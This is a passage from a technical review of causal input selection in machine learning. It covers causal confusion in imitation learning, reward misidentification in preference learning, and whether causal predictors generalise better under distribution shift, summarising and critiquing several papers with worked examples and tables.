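A robot may need more than the parents of the next state. A traffic light does not affect how a car moves, so a method that keeps only what the car can influence, or what influences the car's motion, would discard it. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the reward, a score for how well the task is going, as another target. It finds the reward's parents with the same CMI criterion, then keeps only those parents and the variables that influence them over time.

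They added 40 distractor variables to simulated tasks, 20 that depended on the robot's action and 20 that were random. After training, they replaced all the variables irrelevant to the task with noise. Policies that used the variables their method selected picked up and stacked blocks about as well as before, as did policies given the correct variables. CDL's policies got worse because CDL keeps everything the robot can influence, including blocks the task does not involve.

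### Causal confusion in imitation

Time order rules out effects of the target, but not variables that share a cause with it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later, so the light predicts the driver's next action very well. The network can learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian is in the road.

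Suppose a recording has 100 frames, the driver brakes for ten frames in a row, and the light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is 98% accurate. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking would turn it on. The driver's actions controlled the light in the recording, but the network's actions control it on the road.

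De Haan and colleagues created this situation by adding the expert's previous action to the input in two control tasks (MountainCar and Hopper) and three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a number on the screen. The resulting policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never performed well. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better than the ordinary policy did, but played worse.

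They also cite an experiment in a realistic driving game, in which one of two otherwise identical policies received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the human driver's behavior better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues take this as strong evidence of causal confusion, although nobody altered the past positions to test how the policy used them.

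### Using interventions to choose the inputs

Independence tests on the recordings may not find the real causes of the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the previous state and action determine the car's current position and speed. Once the previous state and action are known, the current position and speed add no information about the expert's action, even though the expert reacts to both. This violates faithfulness, and the PC algorithm would wrongly remove the arrows from position and speed to the action. De Haan and colleagues measured 0.38 and 0.71 bits of mutual information between the action and its two real causes, and 0.65 bits between the action and the irrelevant variable. Given the previous state and action, all three values were below 0.03 bits, and the irrelevant variable's was the highest.

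They therefore used interventions. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, and each corresponds to a mask that hides the other inputs. They trained a single network on randomly chosen masks, with the mask itself as an additional input, so that it could act as a policy for any of the sets. They then looked for the best mask in one of two ways:

- Running the policies and recording the total reward of each attempt.
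- Asking the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagreed most.

To avoid trying every mask, they assumed that each input adds a fixed amount to a mask's score and estimated these amounts by linear regression.

Running the policies identified the correct inputs in MountainCar and Hopper after tens of attempts. In the Atari games, it always improved on the confused policy, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched a policy trained without the added number. Asking the expert helped in the two control tasks but not in the games. However, reward is an indirect guide to causes. A mask can lead to a high reward because it leaves out something the expert used but the task does not require. De Haan and colleagues could check the selected inputs against the known causes in MountainCar and Hopper.

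In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) set the starting state at random and record what the expert does. They need neither rewards nor further advice from the expert. They keep an observation in the input if some part of the starting state is correlated with both that observation and one of the expert's actions soon afterwards, and mask it otherwise. They prove that, under their assumptions and with correct test results, the method never masks a real cause. It can keep an irrelevant observation, because one part of the starting state may affect both the observation and the action separately.

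*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the masks of de Haan and colleagues to the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a modern robot policy that predicts a whole sequence of movements at once. In simulation, a two-armed robot had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed positions during training, and Chen and colleagues removed them for the test.

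| Policy | Success with the extra cubes | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 89% | 23% |
| ACT with masks, best mask found by search | 96% | 82% |
| ACT with masks, random mask | not reported | 48% |

Without the extra cubes, ordinary ACT still touched the red cube in 87% of attempts but lifted it in only 54%. The random mask also did better than ordinary ACT, so part of the improvement came from training with masks and the rest from searching for a good one.

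Varying the number, colour and position of the extra cubes in the training data was an effective alternative. Success without the cubes ranged from 34% to 91% and was highest when the training data included many scenes with few extra cubes. This method needs new demonstrations and some idea of what will change, while the mask search needs trial runs.

### Rewards learned from preferences over robot behaviour

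Instead of demonstrating a task, people can compare pairs of recorded robot movements, and developers can train a reward model on their choices. As with language models, the reward model may learn to reward something that merely accompanies the preferred behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in three simulated tasks. They generated the preferences from a known reward, so they knew its causal parents. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one.

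| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on held-out pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the problem was the reward, not the policy training. In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action. The learned reward also used the arm's joint angles and speeds, and the policy folded the arm and spun it. Removing these non-parents from the input greatly improved performance, and the policy did worse when more of them remained.

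The error in the feeding task was different. If d is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it, the true reward falls as the absolute value of d grows, but the learned reward falls as d grows. The spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings, so both rewards rank the recorded movements in nearly the same way. However, a spoon behind the person's head gets a higher learned reward than one at the mouth. The spoon's position is a real parent of the reward, so a test for reliance on non-parents would not detect this error. To find it, the analyst would have to try spoon positions that are missing from the recordings.

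A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ask people to give a reason for each choice. In their example, a person always prefers the robot to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. The choices alone fit a preference for either size or colour, but the reason "because it picks up the large box" indicates that the preference is for size.

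Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each movement as a vector φ and uses a language model to turn the task description and the reason into vectors θ and ψ. The reward is the inner product φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + remainder.

The reward is the sum of a part that comes from the reason and a part that comes from the remainder. During training, the part from the reason has to predict the person's choice by itself. In one version, the part from the remainder should be equal for both movements. A less strict version only requires it to differ less between the movements than the part from the reason does.

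If size and colour always occur together in training, a network could represent redness along the direction for "large" and still satisfy these rules. A test in which Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours is therefore better evidence. They report that ReCouPLe was up to 1.5 times as accurate as other methods when the data changed in this way, and that policies trained with it did up to twice as well on new tasks. The method also relies on people's stated reasons, which may not be what determined their choices.

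### Where the method breaks down

Hidden state is the most basic problem. Suppose wind moves both a ball and a flag, and nobody measures the wind. The flag's current angle then helps predict the ball's next position even given all the other measured variables, so the test produces an arrow from the flag to the ball. If earlier states still improve the prediction once the current state and action are known, some of the state may be hidden. Adding earlier states to the input can help a dynamics model, but it can harm an imitator by revealing the expert's past actions, as may have happened in the driving game.

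Redundant variables cause the opposite error. If a robot's log contains both its joint angles and its hand position, and each determines the other, neither adds information once the other is known. The test conditions on all other candidates, so it removes both.

Time steps can also be too long for the process. In the colour simulation of Wang, Xiao and colleagues, changing one object's colour can change a second object's and then a third's within one step. The second object responds to the first object's new colour, but the candidate parents include only the first object's old colour. If the first object is the second's only parent, the arrow between them disappears, and the action appears to change the second object directly. The next-step colours can also depend on each other, which violates the assumption of independent transitions.

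Some dependences hold only in certain states. For example, a push moves a block only while the robot is touching it. Suppose the robot is touching the block in 1% of records, and the CMI between the push and the block's next position is 0.5 in those records and zero in the rest. The average is 0.005, so a threshold of 0.01 would miss the arrow from the push to the block's next position. If the test does find the arrow, the graph contains it for every state. A model that predicts movement from a push that doesn't touch the block is then wrong, but it is still relying on a parent.

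Choosing the parents separately for each state can make a model less accurate on unfamiliar states. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested a method that selects one parent for each variable according to the current state. In a simulation where variables had several parents, its accuracy fell from 88% on familiar states to 36% on unfamiliar ones, while CDL's was 97% on both. The method was probably less accurate than CDL on familiar states because it could select only one parent. On unfamiliar states, unusual values can also make it select the wrong parent.

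With images, the analyst first has to find the variables. Neighbouring pixels change together, so their transitions are not independent, and a moving ball appears in different pixels over time. De Haan and colleagues used a network to compress each Atari image into 30 or 50 numbers, which ideally each describe one aspect of the scene. To test how much this separation matters, they mixed the three inputs of MountainCar by rotating them, so each new input contained some of the irrelevant one. The average reward fell from −137 to −145 when they chose masks by running the policies, and from −140 to −165 when they chose masks by asking the expert.

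Chen and colleagues argue that separate variables are unnecessary, because causal links among the inputs do not prevent a network from learning how the action depends on its parents. But if one feature encodes both the red cube and an irrelevant cube, no mask can keep the red cube and hide the other. Their network also describes each image with 153,600 features, so a search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible masks.

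## Do models that use only causal parents hold up better in new settings?

A model that uses only the target's causal parents is the safest choice against large changes in the other variables, as long as its inputs include every parent and the target's equation stays the same. Real data often fail to meet these conditions. In a comparison across 16 tabular tasks, models that used every available input did better, in the setting they were trained on and in a new one.

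### The worst-case guarantee

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the theoretical claim before testing it. Consider every setting Q that could result from fixing the inputs at arbitrary values from outside. The best predictor based on the parents, f_PA, then has the smallest worst-case error of all predictors f:

max over Q of E_Q[L(Y, f_PA(X))] ≤ max over Q of E_Q[L(Y, f(X))],

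where L is the loss. The claim assumes that all the parents are among the inputs, that the interventions leave the target's equation alone, and that no hidden variable affects both the target and its parents.

The worked example shows why this is true. If interventions set the inputs to x1, x2, x3 and x4, then Y = x1 + noise, and a linear predictor with weights a, b, c and d has a mean squared error of

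1 + ((1 − a)·x1 − b·x2 − c·x3 − d·x4)².

The error is always 1 when a = 1 and the other weights are zero, but with any other weights it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the inputs.

This applies to the worst case and does not show which predictor is better under a mild shift. Suppose the new setting only adds a constant t to X2, which still responds to Y. The predictor (X1 + X2 − X3)/2 then has an error of 0.5 + t²/4. It does better than X1 alone until t exceeds 1.41, about 0.7 of X2's standard deviation in the training data. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that the causal inputs gave the best accuracy only under a strong shift.

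### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

Nastl and Hardt collected 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset comes with several domains, such as regions or patient groups, and they held one or more out to serve as the new setting. They sorted the inputs using published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner:

- A causal input almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects it.
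- An arguably causal input is either causal in this strict sense, or affects the target but may also be affected by it, or plausibly affects the target.
- An anti-causal input is almost certainly an effect of the target, and the reverse is hard to argue.

For diabetes, the causal inputs include education, sex and former smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The table shows five of the other tasks.

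| Task | New setting | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | people without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | the South | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Hypertension | overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Hospital mortality | patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

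For each set of inputs, they trained tree ensembles such as XGBoost, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed to withstand shifts. They tried 50 configurations of each method and chose the best using only validation data from the training domains. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

In all 16 tasks, the models with all inputs had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new setting, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal inputs did at least as well as models with only the causal inputs in every task. In seven tasks, the models with only the causal inputs did little more than predict the more common label.

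A less accurate model could still be more stable, so Nastl and Hardt also compared how much accuracy fell between the training domains and the new setting. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all inputs than with the causal inputs. It fell less with the causal inputs only for hospital mortality, where the model always predicted the majority label. Such a model's accuracy changes only when the share of that label changes, so its stability isn't evidence that it learned a causal relationship.

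Adding effects of the target (anti-causal inputs) to the causal inputs also improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks that had them. On their own, these inputs predicted no better than a constant answer in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new setting.

Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in choosing which inputs count as causal could explain the results. They removed the causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the inputs in each of 14 tasks. Almost none of the reduced sets did better than all inputs in the new setting. The exception was in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. The subsets that did better there all left out the skill that the question tests. This skill is clearly a cause of the answer, but different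 schools practise different skills, and a model may have learned too little about those that were rare in its training data. The guarantee would not cover this error because it assumes that the model has the correct predictor from the parents.

### Algorithms in place of expert judgement

Nastl and Hardt got the same outcome when they used causal discovery methods instead of experts to identify causal parents. They ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks and the PC and FCI algorithms on 14.

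| Method | Tasks | Tasks with any parents found | Parents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 6 | 1 | unemployment: household relationship, recent work |
| PC | 14 | 4 | for example, unemployment: occupation, recent work |
| FCI | 14 | 1 | diabetes: high blood pressure |

Several of these "parents" are probably effects. Unemployment reduces how much a person has worked recently, and Nastl and Hardt classify high blood pressure as an effect of diabetes. Models trained on the discovered parents never did better than models trained on the arguably causal inputs.

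The failures suggest that the data violate the methods' assumptions. Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of inputs in four of the six tasks, which is the correct result if the target's equation differs between domains or a hidden variable affects both the target and its parents. With more than 100,000 records in some tasks, the test can detect even a slight violation. Nastl and Hardt also sorted continuous variables into five bins so that the independence tests in PC and FCI would apply, and conditioning on such coarse variables can leave spurious dependences in place. Where PC found no parents, it may only have left the target's edges undirected.

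Eight tasks had enough training domains for methods that learn invariant features, such as invariant risk minimization (IRM) and risk extrapolation (REx), which penalizes differences in error between domains. None of these methods was more accurate than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs, but they were mostly more accurate than ordinary models trained on the causal inputs. Nastl and Hardt point out that this could mean either that the methods found roughly the right causes or that they predict poorly.

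### Were the causes complete?

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings are consistent with the theory but show that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. The most obvious problem is that the lists of causes are incomplete. For hospital mortality, the five causal inputs are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. Other factors also determine whether a patient in intensive care survives, and the theory does not guarantee that a predictor lacking important parents will hold up in new settings. The arguably causal sets are more complete, but they contain possible effects of the target and sometimes nearly all the inputs, such as 39 of 40 for sepsis. It is therefore unsurprising that their loss of accuracy was indistinguishable from that of all inputs in 15 of the 16 tasks.

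The choice of new settings also matters. Education plausibly affects unemployment directly, and excess weight affects blood pressure. If the training data excludes people without a diploma, or people who are overweight, a model cannot learn from it how the target behaves in the excluded group, whichever inputs it uses.

So the study is weak evidence against the theorem but strong evidence against the common advice to keep only the inputs that experts are sure are causes. Nastl and Hardt also suggest that using all the inputs may work because the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. If the proportions depend only on the inputs, the best classifier that uses all the inputs is the same in every domain.

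Causal knowledge may help more in constructing a model's inputs than in deciding which ones to exclude. *CAFE* (2026), unrelated to the auditing method CAFÉ, uses an approximate causal graph to construct new inputs from existing ones without limiting the model to parents. When the experimenters shifted the inputs but kept the target's equation fixed, the method's performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. Under real shifts in US census data, from California to Texas or Ohio and from 2014 to 2018, it kept 91% to 95% of its original performance. These results support using causal structure to build inputs, but they do not test whether a model should drop its non-parents.

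### Hidden common causes and their proxies

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the results of Nastl and Hardt to hidden common causes. For instance, state economic policy may affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps. If a hidden variable like this changes between settings, the relationship between the measured parents and the target also changes. A non-causal input can then help as a proxy for the hidden variable.

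A small example shows how. Let H be hidden, and let P be a measured effect of H that has no influence on Y:

X1 := H + noise
Y := X1 + H + noise
P := H + noise

H and all the noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1 in training. In the new setting, H has a mean of 3.

| Predictor | Error in training | Error in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| X1, with its true causal effect of 1 | 2 | 11 |
| X1, with its best training weight of 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
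| X1 and P: (4·X1 + P)/3 | 1.33 | 2.33 |

The predictor that relies on a non-cause performs best of the three in both settings, and the one with the correct causal effect performs worst. A more precise proxy would help even more.

Reddy and colleagues similarly found in a simulation that a regression on one input got the direction of its effect wrong because a hidden variable differed between environments. Adding a proxy for the hidden variable reduced the error. IRM, REx and Group DRO (which minimizes the error in the worst training environment) learned the same wrong direction as ordinary regression.

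They also offer a general argument based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They split the information that a model's predictions carry about the target into several parts. The main part is the information that the model's features carry about the target within each environment. They subtract whatever the final prediction fails to use. The other four parts measure differences between environments, each with a weight of one half. They add the differences in the features and in the target, then subtract the differences in the features given the target and in the target given the features.

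Reddy and colleagues then argue that the last four parts cancel if a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the target, and either the inputs cause the target or the target causes the inputs. If so, a model should learn how the inputs relate to the target within each environment instead of looking only for what is invariant across environments.

The split is correct, but the four parts do not always cancel. Suppose two equally common environments differ so much that either the input or the target alone is enough to tell which one a record came from. The two positive parts are then half a bit each and the two negative parts are zero, so the four add up to one bit.

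Their measurements also have a problem. They report that all four differences are present in eight of the benchmark tasks and take this as a sign of hidden common causes. But for seven of the tasks, the estimated difference in the target given the inputs is between 1.9 and 2.1, which cannot be right because the targets are yes-or-no variables and can carry at most one bit of information. Differences of all four kinds could also arise without any hidden variable, for example if states have different rules for food stamps. Proxies are a plausible explanation for Nastl and Hardt's results, but these measurements do not establish it.

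Reddy and colleagues' accuracy figures are easier to interpret. The table shows average accuracy in the new settings, with inputs sorted as Nastl and Hardt sorted them.

| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
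| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strictly causal inputs did worst with all five methods. But with three of them, the arguably causal inputs, which leave out only the least plausible ones, did slightly better than all inputs. The figures are averages over five randomly chosen configurations, which may disadvantage methods that need careful tuning, such as IRM and REx. In slides for the 2026 conference version, Reddy and colleagues report accuracies in new settings of 80.9% for an ordinary neural network, 79.6% for Group DRO and 65.5% for IRM.

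### A few labelled examples from the new setting

All these comparisons assume that a developer has to choose a model without any labelled data from the new setting. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask what causal knowledge is worth if she has a few such examples. They illustrate the problem with skin cancer, Y, which has two causes and two symptoms:

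Y := X1 + X2 + noise
X3 := Y + noise
X4 := Y + noise

Every noise term and both causes have variance 1. In the new setting, the equations for X1, X2 and X3 each gain a constant t, while the one for X4 stays the same. The table gives the error of four linear models trained in the old setting.

| Inputs | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
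| X1, X2 and X4 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X1 and X2 (the parents) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 only | 2 + t² | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Using the parents alone is never best here. Using all inputs is best for small shifts, and once t exceeds 1.22, it is best to use the parents and the symptom whose equation has not changed. The last row shows how a model can fail when its list of parents is incomplete. If the training environments differ only in X1, invariant causal prediction returns only X1, and the resulting model fails when X2 shifts.

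A developer who does not know how the new setting differs from the old one can train one model per plausible set of inputs and use examples from the new setting to choose among them. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new examples needed to match the best candidate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the smallest gap in new-setting error between the best candidate and any other. The result assumes that data from the old setting are plentiful, that the best candidate's error is close to the lowest any linear model could achieve, and that the number of new examples meets a minimum that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs.

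The procedure first fits a model to half of the new examples and discards candidates that differ too much from it, to avoid ending up with a model much worse than one trained on the new examples alone. It then uses the other half to average the remaining candidates, discards those far from the average, and repeats. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples has a weaker guarantee.

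Every other method also needs more examples when the margin is smaller. Kostin and colleagues prove that if the number of examples is below a constant divided by the margin, every algorithm has cases in which it is fairly likely to miss the best possible error by at least an eighth of the margin. This is true even with two candidates and unlimited data from the old setting. In the skin cancer example, the margin between the top two rows is 0.83 at t = 3 but only 0.02 at t = 1.3, so telling them apart takes about 40 times as many examples at t = 1.3. Choosing the wrong one there also adds only 0.02 to the error. Causal knowledge is therefore most valuable after a large shift, when a few examples are enough to identify the models that no longer work.

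They tested the procedure on three real datasets:

- In the light tunnel of a Causal Chamber, the test rig mentioned earlier, the candidates were the sets accepted by invariant causal prediction. The model trained on all inputs in the old settings had the highest error in the new one, and the intersection of the accepted sets also did worse than the new procedure. The procedure had a low error with few new examples.
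- In a second experiment with the light tunnel, models predicted brightness from camera images. IRM, Group DRO and ordinary training produced very similar models, all with high errors, because the training environments were not diverse enough. The procedure combined 21 candidates and was the only method that stayed close to the better of the best candidate and a model trained on the new examples.
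- For ten genes in human cells, invariant causal prediction accepted no set at all. The candidates were all 512 subsets of the other nine genes, so this experiment used no causal knowledge and cannot show its value.

Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariance methods often perform worse than ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. The available environments are usually not enough to identify the invariant set, and even the correct set may predict poorly in the setting of interest.

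### Naming the shift that would make reliance harmful

Relying on a non-parent is therefore a risk under some shifts, but not a defect in itself. The table shows which shifts matter in the report's main worked example, X1 → Y → X2 ← X3 with X1 → X4. Each row adds 2 to one variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged.

| Equation that changes | (X1 + X2 − X3)/2 | 0.2·X4 + 0.6·X2 − 0.6·X3 | X1 |
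|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| X1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 1 |
| X2 | 1.5 | 2.04 | 1 |
| X3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| X4 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Y | 1.5 | 1.24 | 5 |

The first model relies on two non-parents, but among changes to the inputs' equations, only a change to X2's equation worsens its predictions. The second model lacks the parent X1 and uses X4 in its place, so changes to the equations for X1 and X4 also worsen its predictions. The usual ranking reverses in the last row, where the target's own equation changes, for instance because a hidden cause becomes more common. The model that uses only the parent is then by far the worst, because it doesn't use X2, an effect of the target that reflects the change.

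Kostin and colleagues give a general rule for graphs without hidden common causes. If the target's equation stays the same, the largest invariant set contains every variable except the effects of the target whose own equations change and the descendants of those effects. An analyst who finds that a model relies on a non-parent can use this to name the dangerous shift:

1. Trace whether the input is connected to the target as an effect, through a common cause or through selection.
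2. Name the equation or selection rule that would have to change for the connection to weaken or reverse. For an effect, this is usually the effect's own equation, as when a hospital replaces its scanner.
3. Decide whether such a change is likely where the model will be used, and how large it could be.
4. Apply a change of that size to test data and compare the model with one that uses only the parents. In the worked example, reliance on X2 becomes a disadvantage once X2's average shifts by more than 1.41.

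Nastl and Hardt mention a case in which models trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 lost much of their accuracy when the hospital changed its information system in 2008. The models remained surprisingly accurate if the researchers first grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity into one input. The harmful shift was in how staff and software recorded the patients' condition, so the remedy was to make the inputs depend less on the recording system, not to remove every effect of the illness.

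A model that relies on causal parents can also fail in a new setting. Nastl and Hardt describe a dataset of pneumonia patients, collected to find those whom doctors could safely treat at home. Patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If the treatment is not among the inputs, asthma is a parent of survival in these data, so a test for reliance on non-parents would not flag it. But patients treated at home do not get intensive care, so using the model for its intended purpose would change the equation that determines survival.
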